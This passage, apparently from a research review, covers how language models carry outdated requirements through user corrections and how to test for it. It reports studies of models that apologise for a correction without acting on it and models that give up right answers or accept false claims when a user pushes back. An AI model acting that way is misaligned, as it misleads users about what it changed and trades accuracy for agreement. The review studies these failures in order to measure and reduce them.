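In coding, the models acknowledged the correction 7.1 percentage points more often than they revised their answer. They failed to revise 13.6 per cent of the time, so between 7.1 and 13.6 per cent of the answers must have acknowledged the correction without acting on it. In writing, the models revised more often than they acknowledged the correction, because they often changed the text without mentioning the correction. Up to 5.7 per cent of the writing answers could still have acknowledged it and changed nothing, but the averages would not show this.

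Across all tasks, Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it revised its behaviour, and Flash did the opposite, so an apology is poor evidence of whether a model has revised. "Revised" is a weak standard too, since it records only whether the model changed its behaviour after the correction. The assistant in the memo example would probably pass because it added root causes and mitigation steps.

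A model can remember a correction and still not apply it. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the rules in force and the rules the user had withdrawn before writing each answer. On conversations similar to its training data, the model got the entire list right on 92 per cent of turns. But it followed 25.8 per cent of the withdrawn rules they counted, compared with 11.0 per cent for the model without this training. The training would have looked successful in a test that only had the model state what the user currently wanted.

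### Proposals that the user accepts or rejects

Chen and colleagues designed Intent-Eval to test whether models confuse what the user has mentioned with what the user wants. It contains 414 tasks in maths, code, database queries and tool calls, and each task appears in four matched conversations. The bag example shows how they differ:

| Conversation | What the user adds after saying "four bags" | Correct total |
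|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | $300 |
| Neutral | Two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 |
| Rejected change | A proposal of two bags, then "Ignore that revision." | $300 |
| Accepted change | The same proposal, then "Let it change as proposed." | $150 |

The user then gives the weight and the price, and only the final answer counts. Of the four single-turn controls, one states the original task and another simply says "two bags" from the start. The other two state the original task and add the proposal at the end, followed by the user's decision. These are the average scores of eight models, in per cent:

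| Version of the task | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.73 | 55.43 |
| Changed task, stated directly | 90.85 | – |
| Neutral questions | – | 51.00 |
| Accepted change | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| Rejected change | 84.21 | 47.37 |

The changed tasks are barely harder than the originals when the user states them directly. But in conversation, a rejected change lowers performance by 8.06 points, compared with 5.55 for an accepted one, even though rejecting the change leaves the task unchanged.

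Part of the loss has little to do with the change. The two neutral questions alone lower the score by 4.43 points. Compared with the neutral conversation, which has the same number of user messages, the accepted change lowers the score by only 1.12 points and the rejected change by 3.63. An evaluator who compared the accepted change only with the original conversation would attribute the loss to the old requirement, even though most of it also occurs when the user only asks about that requirement.

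Chen and colleagues call the problem "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion". This explains why both decisions can cause errors, but not why rejection should cause more. Rejection probably causes more because a model that simply uses the latest number is right by luck after an acceptance and wrong after a rejection. "Ignore that revision" also doesn't mention four bags, so the model has to find the right number in an earlier message. Evaluators could test this explanation by restating the value in the rejection, as in "No, keep it at four bags", and checking whether the difference in errors shrinks.

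Adding a proposal and a decision to a single message lowers the score by 5.74 points if the user accepts the proposal and 7.52 if the user rejects it, almost the same as in conversation. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so its own earlier answer can't be causing the drop. Apparently, a stale value can lower the score just by being in the text, although an earlier draft might add to the effect in other cases.

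Some results differ greatly from the averages. Across all four types of task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same with an accepted change (62 per cent) as without one (61 per cent), and about 3 points worse with a rejected one. Its score fell 7 points with neutral questions, almost entirely because its score on code fell from 88 to 58 per cent. Qwen3.7-Flash scored 99 per cent on the original code conversations, 94 after a rejected change and only 44 after an accepted one.

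The code tasks are unusual because every change renames the required function. A program that defines both the old and new names fails, even if it works. The old name is literally residue, but many programmers would consider it sensible to keep it as an alias.

### Finding the old value in the errors

Chen and colleagues also took tasks that a model solved in the original conversation but failed after a proposal, and searched the final response for the value that no longer applied. Across ten models, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection (59.63 per cent). After an acceptance, the replaced value appeared in 201 of 649 new errors (30.97 per cent).

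In one case, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposes $0.90 for Jairus and then rejects it. The correct difference in their earnings is $6, but GPT-5.6-Luna uses the rejected rate and answers $8. In another, Greta has a pay cheque of $2,400, saves half and spends 20 per cent on a car payment. The user raises the car payment to 21 per cent, which leaves $696, but Claude Sonnet 5 still uses 20 per cent and answers $720.

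These two errors are hard to explain in any other way, but the percentages are less certain. The search covers explanations and code comments, so it would count a response that mentions the rejected value only to say that it no longer applies. Small numbers can also appear in a response by chance, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the old value appears in correct answers, which would provide a baseline. About 69 per cent of the new errors after an accepted change showed no sign of the old value, so most of those errors either have another cause or were influenced by the old value in a way the search didn't detect.

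### Repeated rejections

In a longer test, the user proposes and rejects up to four different values for the same requirement. A matched conversation has the same number of user messages, but they only ask neutral questions. The pooled results for four smaller models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) are:

| Proposals or pairs of questions | Neutral questions (%) | Rejected proposals (%) |
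|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.58 | 47.58 |
| 1 | 43.95 | 32.19 |
| 2 | 41.53 | 27.08 |
| 3 | 40.12 | 25.87 |
| 4 | 39.45 | 26.81 |

The first rejection lowers the score by 15.39 points, which is most of the eventual 20.77-point drop. After four rounds, the rejected proposals have lowered the score by 12.64 points more than the same number of neutral messages, so the extra turns can't account for the whole drop.

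Further discussion doesn't help the models recover from an outdated value. When the user made a decision and then asked four pairs of neutral questions, accuracy fell by another 2.72 points after a rejection and 3.50 after an acceptance.

### Different histories, same specification

A coding agent works on a whole repository, so an old requirement can survive in many more places. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives agents different histories that all end in the same specification. In one task, a program looks up stored secrets such as passwords. It must raise an error if a required secret is missing, but return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. The direct history states both rules once. Another history first asks for different behaviour, then explicitly replaces it with the same two rules.

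Of the other three main histories, one repeats the final specification, one splits it over several messages, and one adds a temporary requirement and then cancels it. The agent sees the full history before it starts and gets a fresh copy of the repository each time, so no half-finished code from an earlier turn can mislead it.

The experiment covers five tasks from real projects and fourteen combinations of a model and an agent program. On average, the history made almost no difference. The success rate was 78.8 per cent for the direct version and 78.7 per cent for the other four. Success was slightly higher when the history replaced a requirement (81.1 per cent) or cancelled one (80.3 per cent), but five tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

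The results look more worrying when individual runs are compared. In 100 cases, an agent succeeded with the direct version and had valid results for all the other histories. In 35 of these cases, it failed on at least one of those histories.

But an agent's behaviour varies between runs, and four more runs give it four more chances to fail. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of passing any single run has a 34 per cent chance of failing at least one of four more (1 − 0.9⁴), even if the request stays the same. The 35 failures could therefore be mostly random variation. Running the direct version four more times and counting failures in the same way would control for this, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't provide this baseline.

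The pattern of failures also gives little support to stale framing as the main cause. Repeating the specification, which leaves no old requirement behind, produced 19 failures, more than replacing a requirement (8), cancelling one (13) or splitting the request (11). *SpecPath* shows that a stable average can hide unreliable behaviour, but it doesn't show that the revisions caused the unreliability.

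Its method of checking the tests is worth copying. Before running any agent, the researchers confirmed that a correct program passed and the unchanged repository failed. They also wrote programs that each broke only one requirement and confirmed that the relevant test caught each of them. Two reviewers then read the histories without the answer key and had to recover the same final requirements. The reviewers found four of the repeated specifications ambiguous, and the researchers rewrote them.

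### A test recipe

A test for the old framing needs a case where the old and new readings produce different results. Suppose a user asks for a function to calculate a customer's average order value, first saying to leave out cancelled orders and later saying to include them. If the test data has completed orders of $10 and $20 and a cancelled order of $60, the old rule gives $15 and the new rule gives $30. Any other result is a different kind of error. Without a cancelled order in the data, both rules would give the same average, so the test couldn't show which one the function used. The decoys in IntentFlux had to meet the same requirement.

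For open-ended work, the tester should list the markers of the old framing before running the test. For the memo, they might be an opening about strategy, a description of the failure as a learning moment, and no account of when the rollout broke. Each marker should be common when the user wants a board memo and rare when the user asks for a postmortem from the start. A marker that fails either check is weak evidence about whether the correction worked.

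Then run the corrected conversation alongside these controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Final task in one message | The task is too hard, or the marker appears anyway |
| Final task over several turns, with no wrong reading | The loss comes from receiving the task in pieces |
| Same number of turns, with neutral questions | Extra discussion does the harm |
| Old reading stated again after a rejected change | The model just uses the latest value |
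| Correction before the request | The order of the messages matters |
| Every version repeated several times | The difference is random variation |

A developer with little time should keep at least the single message, the neutral questions and the repeats.

A program should detect the marker wherever possible. If the test needs a model as judge, the model should come from outside the tested families and should not be shown which version each answer came from. The test should include some answers with deliberately planted residue, and people should mark a sample without seeing the judge's scores. Zhu checked the marker detector against human labels on 182 outputs. The detector found every case the humans had marked, and 95.1 per cent of its detections matched their labels. The few disagreements turned out to be cases the humans had missed. Outputs that the program can't read should be counted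 separately, because a formatting error isn't evidence that the residue has gone.

Finally, a test should score remembering, acknowledging and revising separately. To test remembering, an evaluator can ask the model what the user now wants and compare its reply with the true request, as *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* does. The evaluator should ask this in a copy of the conversation, because the question can change the behaviour under test. When Varshney and Yadav told an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to write out the current rules before each answer, it followed more of the withdrawn rules (16.2 per cent instead of 10.9) and fewer of the active ones (58.7 per cent instead of 79.3).

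A reply acknowledges a correction if it recognises the change. Revision needs two scores, one for meeting the new requirement and one for removing the old marker, because the postmortem memo could contain every root cause and still open with strategy. Evaluators should record all these scores for each conversation instead of comparing averages. If the model can state the new request but its answer still contains the marker, the model received the correction but didn't fully apply it. If it can't state the new request, evaluators should first check the exact input, because the correction may no longer be there.

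## Finding out why the earlier framing persists

If board-meeting language turns up in the corrected memo, the old framing has survived, but the language alone doesn't show why. There are four main explanations:

- The model continues its own earlier answer.
- The model doesn't work out what the user now means.
- The old content stays influential because it is still in the input, or the model gives too little attention to the message that matters.
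- Training rewarded the model for giving a complete answer immediately.

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same memo, but they call for different fixes. Deleting the board draft should help if the model is copying it, but it wouldn't help if the model is treating a postmortem as a kind of executive briefing.

### Continuing an earlier answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models fail mostly because they continue their own output. They define *contextual inertia* as a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when new instructions arrive, even if part of that reasoning no longer holds. In one example, the user asks what John's physical therapy costs and supplies the details one at a time. Before the user mentions a price, the model brings up insurance that covers 80 per cent of the bill. The user then gives the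 price, $125 an hour for 24 hours. The correct answer is $3,000, but the model deducts the imaginary insurance and answers $600.

To measure this tendency, they had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the answer before it. Most followed it closely, and the ratings were similar whether the final answer was right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings showed the same pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models reuse their earlier reasoning regardless of its quality.

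However, when a user corrects one number in a maths problem, a good answer should keep the same steps and change only the numbers. Such an answer scores 4 out of 5 for similarity, so high similarity is weak evidence of a stale framing.

GPT-4o also sorted the wrong final answers by cause. It attributed about 70 to 90 per cent of them to earlier answers that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The sample included only problems that the model solved in one message more than 70 per cent of the time, so the breakdown doesn't describe failures in general. The categories also have no obvious place for a model that misread the user or copied an outdated value from the user's own message. And since GPT-4o only read the transcripts, it couldn't tell whether an earlier error caused a later one or whether both had the same cause.

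A better test is to change the model's earlier answers and keep the user's messages the same. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) does this with logs of real conversations. In one, the user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asks for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model carries a UMAP setting over into the new program and creates a bug when the old code is in its input, but writes a correct program when the old code is removed.

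Claude Haiku 4.5 found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2 (14.3 per cent). The most common type, with 39 cases, was "intent override", in which the model follows an assumption or structure from an earlier answer instead of the latest instruction. This closely resembles the memo failure. For the 96 cases in the three most common types, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text or code of the same length. The carry-over disappeared every time, so length alone can't explain it. But a model can hardly reuse code that is no longer in its input, and some of the 96 cases might also have disappeared if the model had generated another response from the original history.

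Removing earlier answers has mixed effects on overall quality. Across four models, replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping the full text. Replacing the answers with a bare placeholder made responses slightly worse on average, and deleting the user's earlier messages as well made them much worse. Removing answers should do little harm when the latest message makes sense by itself, which was true of 36.4 per cent of user turns. Removal also recovered part of the accuracy lost when users revealed maths problems in pieces. But it makes responses worse when the user refers to something the assistant wrote. For example, if the assistant has supplied a list of references, it needs that list to understand "The second one is not working".

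Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier answers. It keeps them only if

$$\hat{P}(\text{full history gives the better response}) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of earlier answers}}{\text{average length}} \ge \tau$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length and $\tau$ is the threshold. The rule preserved over 99 per cent of the performance of the full history while using 87 per cent of the tokens. This is mainly a saving in cost, because the rule roughly matches the full history, including whatever harm the full history does.

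If a model's own earlier answers caused most of the loss in conversation, removing them should restore most of the single-turn score. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on split requests with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite its final answer. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though about a third of the conversations had done clearly worse than the single-turn control. Much of the loss therefore seems to have another cause, since the edited input contains little except the pieces of the user's request, and Laban and colleagues' models did almost as well as normal when they received those pieces as a list. The placeholder may also have kept the score down, because a model that sees a row of one-word replies might write a thinner final answer.

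On a smaller set of 264 conversations, the short placeholder raised scores by 0.069 and a version padded to the original length raised them by 0.068, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the history.

Some effects are also large even though the average is small. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one answer at a time. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replacements, any of which could have improved it, so some of the changes could be random variation, as in *SpecPath*. Rewording the earlier answers without changing their content would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

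The old answer could matter because the model wrote it or just because it is there, and the evidence so far doesn't show which. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests this by changing who the answer is attributed to. A model could revise an earlier answer, which was either visible or hidden. When the visible answer was its own, the model tended to keep it. When the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model, it changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2 per cent) as hidden (31.3 per cent).

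*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar bias, with models often missing errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Both results suggest that a model treats its own text differently from other text. But they concern right and wrong answers, and it isn't clear that the same bias applies to a choice of audience or tone.

### Misreading what the user means

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model can do the task but has the wrong idea of what the task is. They express this by splitting the probability of a response $R$ to a conversation $C$ into two parts, where $I$ is a possible intent:

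$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ describes how the model interprets the conversation, and $P(R \mid I)$ describes how it responds given that interpretation. On this account, the memo assistant can write a good postmortem but has not inferred that the user wants one.

Their repair puts a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. The Mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant answers that. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. Only five tasks of each type supplied the examples. These are the average scores on split requests, in per cent:

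| Model | One message | Several turns | Several turns, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Forgetting seems an unlikely cause. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5.

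But the improvement doesn't prove that the assistant had misread the user. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, so its earlier answers are gone too. One of the Mediator's example rules is to ignore the AI's responses. A model that had understood the user but was copying its old answer would also improve.

The loss of about 13 to 20 points that remains after rewriting is better evidence for misreading. The assistant now receives one message and no history, so most of that loss probably comes from requests that the Mediator rewrote incorrectly or incompletely. Working out the final request from a conversation is apparently hard even for a model used only for that task.

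The equation also assumes that, given the user's intent, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the model's response. The rival explanation, contextual inertia, is that it does, so the equation rules out that explanation by assumption. The assumption also looks false, because GPT-4o still scored well below its single-turn control after the user had repeated every piece of the request.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the user has left out information. This may be true of many real users, but it doesn't apply to the benchmark, where the user has supplied all the information by the last turn.

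If a model fails because it misreads the request, it should also describe the request incorrectly when asked, and restating the request in full should fix its answer even with the old draft still in the input. Tack and colleagues tested models on changing requests, and their results partly fit both predictions. GPT 5.1 described the request less accurately after the changes that hurt its answers most, and a restatement recovered some, but not all, of GPT 5.5's loss on database queries.

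### Old content that stays influential

An outdated value can cause errors even when the question is clear and the model has not yet written anything. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list that assigned several values in turn to the same variable, then asked for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right on equally long lists in which no value changed. Its accuracy fell as old values accumulated, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the correct variable.

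They then looked for the current value inside the model, using dialogues about preferences for meals, music and learning. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read information from the model's internal activity. When Qwen answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2 per cent. A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read, but the models clearly hadn't lost the current value.

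The likely problem is in *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In Qwen, old values took a larger share of attention when the model failed than when it succeeded, by 19.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If $s_c$ is the attention score of the current value, $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the scores of the $k$ old ones, and $T$ is a scaling constant, then

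$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose the current value gets three times the weight of each old one. With one old value in the text, the model picks the current value 75 per cent of the time. With five, this falls to 37.5 per cent (3 out of 8), even though the current value still has more weight than any other single value.

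To test whether attention causes the errors, Guo and colleagues shifted it from the old values to the current one without retraining the model. For comparison, they left attention alone and stated the current value in words just before the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention shifted | Current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
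| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Misreading doesn't easily explain the Llama results, because both models still got about a third of the questions wrong when the input stated the answer immediately before the question. A plain reminder was enough for Qwen and Mistral. The shift in attention isn't a practical repair for most developers, because it needs access to the model's internals and a program that already knows which value is current. A simpler version, which shifted attention by a fixed amount, corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

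Mentioning the old value again can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the user says it no longer applies. In one comparison, the wording and number of mentions stayed the same, and only the position of an explicitly outdated mention changed. Moving it closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

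Psychologists call this kind of problem *proactive interference*, in which earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall. *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarises tests in which language models became steadily less accurate as the number of replaced values grew, even though the correct value came right before the question. Telling the model to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly. Researchers disagree about which old values cause the most errors. Guo and colleagues found that it was mostly recent ones, while *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that it was the earliest. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that errors shifted from recent values to older ones as the number of updates grew.

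Current models handle far more of these simple updates. GPT-5 answered all 36 questions correctly when the text contained 256 old values. But Guo and colleagues found failures in newer models on logs of 2,048 operations, where GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Those questions require a model to work through a long chain of moves, so many of the errors may be mistakes made along the way.

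The memo contains one correction rather than hundreds, but the board draft repeats the old framing in its headings, tone and choice of detail, so it might act like many old values at once. That would also make it hard to tell interference from a model continuing its own answer.

Interference can also outweigh a clear statement that something was wrong. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, after a failed tool call. Among four possible next actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Comparing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the call's presence in the transcript accounted for 83 per cent of the increase, while the content of the error message made little difference. A "do not repeat" instruction didn't reduce the effect.

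Deleting the failed call and trying again was no better. This put the model back in the situation that had produced the call, and exact repeats became 2.6 times as common. For the memo, this suggests that removing the draft helps only if the correction stays. But Gumaan's transcripts present the failed call as the model's own, so we can't tell from them whether the same text would have influenced the model as much if it had come from a user.

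The evidence about attention also has a gap. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined models that repeat an answer after the prompt has negated it. Changing selected parts of the attention mechanism reduced the repetition in all four models tested. But the models didn't retrieve the old answer more strongly when they failed than when they succeeded, so the changes may have corrected the error without acting on its original cause.

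### Too little attention to the relevant message

Attention might also fail by moving away from an instruction that still applies. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that the share of attention on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fell from turn to turn as models drifted away from it. This correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) shows two failures in which a Llama model attended mostly to the newest instruction.

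This could explain why a model returns to the old framing several turns after a correction. It doesn't explain the memo well, because the correction there is the newest instruction, and extra attention to it should help.

A model can also break an instruction that it can repeat accurately. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, then asked them to revise their proposals, for example by making them more novel or adding a component. In a separate copy of the conversation, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly. Yet the share of proposals that stretched or broke a constraint ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 42.1 to 98.7 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

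Most of these proposals only stretched a constraint. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6 per cent of the proposals they checked after this pressure, compared with 7.7 per cent of those written in one turn. Kruthof doesn't claim to know the cause. It can't be forgetting, but some models may have been trying to satisfy the latest message, since a request for one more component can conflict with a limit on time or money. The user never corrects anything in these conversations, so they are indirect evidence about stale framings.

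### Training that rewards an immediate answer

Liu and colleagues also suggest that models guess so early because training rewards helpful responses and often penalises evasive ones, making a plausible guess a better strategy than repeated questions. They don't test this explanation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* adds that developers still mostly train and test models on complete, single-turn requests, which would give models little practice at revising.

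The evidence that training matters is indirect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite another researcher's results from training a version of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for withholding an answer when information was missing. On split requests, the model's multi-turn score rose from 55 to 76 per cent of its single-turn score. A different reward can therefore reduce the problem, but this doesn't prove that the original rewards caused it.

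*Self-Correction Bench* points to a lack of correction examples in the training data. Models that had seen few such examples rarely produced words like "But" or "However" after their own errors, though they did when assessing errors from elsewhere. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which suggests that the models could correct themselves but seldom did.

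A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, rewarding one for a complete answer at every turn and the other only for the final answer. If the first copy guessed earlier and also kept more of the wrong framing after corrections, that would support the training explanation. Earlier guessing alone wouldn't be enough, because it would explain where the wrong framing comes from but not why it survives the correction.

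### Growing confidence and the comparison with people

A model might also become more certain of a framing just by elaborating on it. Harshavardhan (2026) tested this in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* by asking three models neutral follow-up questions, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Confidence fell by about 3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

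The study used only 15 questions per model in this condition, and some of its other results look doubtful. When Gemini answered the same questions in separate sessions, the measured mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.327 to almost zero. Gemini can't carry over what it learned in one session to the next, so the measurement may be flawed. For now there is little reason to think that rising confidence explains why earlier framings persist.

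People show similar-looking habits. In *anchoring*, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and in the *continued influence effect*, people keep using information after learning that it was false. These analogies help describe the memo failure but don't explain it. A person has to rely on memory, whereas the model receives the board draft again word for word. The patterns also differ. In all 39 models that *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* tested, older information interfered with newer information more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual result in comparable human experiments.

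### Separating the explanations in one experiment

A developer can test three of the explanations on the same corrected memo by changing one part of the conversation at a time. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause:

| Change to the conversation | Model continues its own draft | Model misreads the user | Old content interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the draft with a neutral placeholder | Residue disappears | Residue remains | Residue disappears |
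| Keep the draft but say a colleague wrote it | Residue falls | No change | No change |
| Keep the draft and add a complete statement of the request | No change | Residue disappears | Residue may fall slightly |
| Remove the draft, but have the user mention a board meeting and rule it out | No residue | No residue if the user is clear | Some residue |

Removing the draft can't distinguish copying from interference, so the developer also needs the version with the colleague's draft. That draft should go in a user message, because GPT-5.2 treated even random text as its own when the text appeared in the assistant's place. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests with unrelated filler, the model apologised for its "earlier replies".

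## Telling a valid correction from a mistaken one

In the tests so far, the user's latest decision is right by definition, so a system could do well by accepting everything the user says. That system would rewrite the memo for the postmortem, but it would also wrongly agree that Alexander Zverev won the 2021 Australian Open. A useful system has to revise its answer when a correction is valid and keep it when the correction is mistaken.

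### Authority over intent and over fact

Many corrections are easy to judge once it is clear what the user is correcting. Users have the final say over what they want, but on factual questions, such as arithmetic or whether antibiotics cure flu, a correction is only evidence, and its weight depends on what supports it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its rules for model behaviour, justifies following users' instructions by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. That is a good reason to defer to users about their goals, but not to accept their arithmetic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction by setting three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift towards the user, and a resulting loss of quality or truth. The tennis answer meets all three, while a properly revised memo meets only the first two and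 so isn't sycophantic.

Some corrections are harder to classify as valid or mistaken. The user is probably the best source on when the rollout broke, but can still misremember. A statement that looks like a factual error may also be an instruction. If a teacher says "take pi as 3" for a classroom exercise, the model should use 3, because the teacher is setting a rule for the task.

A single message can also contain both kinds of correction. Suppose the memo user writes, "This is for the postmortem. Say we were down for 40 minutes, from 14:10 to 15:00." The change of purpose is valid, but 14:10 to 15:00 is 50 minutes. The model should still replace the board-meeting framing with one suited to a postmortem, and it should point out the mismatch so that the error doesn't end up in the record. It shouldn't silently change 40 to 50, because one of the times might be the mistake, and only the user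 can find out.

The model also has to make its objection easy to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively, and argues that the position, phrasing and frequency of the pushback all matter. A user could easily overlook a note about the missing ten minutes at the bottom of a two-page memo.

### What happens when the user asks "Are you sure?"

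Linguists use the word *repair* for the ways people fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding in a conversation. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how five models respond when a user starts a repair. The models answered 2,511 maths problems that have a solution and 2,600 that don't, for example because a number is missing. The user then replied in one of three ways:

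- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number 36 is never the right answer. These are the results for the solvable problems, with ranges that cover the three replies:

| Model | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5 | about 5–10 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7 | about 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3 | 11.8–23.5 |
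| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1 | 62–70 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2 | up to 62.1 |

When challenged, GPT-4o almost never gives up a right answer, but it rarely fixes a wrong one. DeepSeek fixes most of its wrong answers and abandons a large share of its right ones. Since 95 per cent of its answers were right at the start, it had only about 125 wrong answers to fix and almost 2,400 right ones to lose, so the challenge spoiled far more answers than it corrected. Claude's rate of fixing wrong answers is uncertain because it made only about 50 mistakes on these problems.

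The exact figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are also doubtful. An appendix gives their average accuracy after the challenge as 37 and 40 per cent, which is too low to be consistent with the retention rates in the table. But both sets of figures show that these two models lost many right answers.

The right response to a problem without a solution is to say that it has none. The models did this only 18 to 45 per cent of the time at first, which left more errors for a challenge to correct. After a challenge, DeepSeek improved from 18 to 54 per cent on average and Claude from 42 to 48, while GPT-4o stayed at about 40. But Claude answered 36 on the unsolvable problems 1,127 times when the user suggested it, although it kept 98 per cent of its right answers on the solvable ones. Apparently it can resist a suggestion when it has a calculation to rely on, but often gives in otherwise.

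The experiment can't show how well the models accept a valid correction, because the user never supplies the right answer. If the suggested number were right half the time, the experiment would test both whether the models accept valid corrections and whether they reject mistaken ones, using the same wording for each.

### Why one model can be both stubborn and compliant

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this mixture. As the previous section described, models tend to keep an answer that they can see and that appears to be their own. The same experiments found a second bias in the opposite direction.

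In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0 per cent of the time if that answer was hidden from it and 39.2 per cent if it was visible. The researchers compared the change in Gemma's confidence with the change Bayes' rule would produce. With the answer hidden, contrary advice had about 2.6 times the effect it should have had, while supportive advice had about 1.1 times. With the answer visible, contrary advice still had twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer.

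Whether Gemma changed its answer depended on its initial confidence. In one condition, the adviser was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two options, so its advice should have had no effect. But when Gemma couldn't see its initial answer, it still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77 per cent. Above that level, it quickly became resistant to switching. The same model can therefore look compliant or stubborn depending on how hard it finds the question.

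The two biases can also partly cancel each other out. Gemma's confidence was 0.21 too high when its own answer was visible and it got no advice, and 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it. When its answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, its confidence was 0.09 too high. An evaluator who tested only that last condition would conclude that the model was nearly well calibrated.

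### A clinical test of sticking and switching

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. They turned each multiple-choice question into a conversation in which the model first chose between two options, then saw the others one at a time and each time kept its answer or switched. One switch to a wrong option counted as a failure, even if the model would have switched back later.

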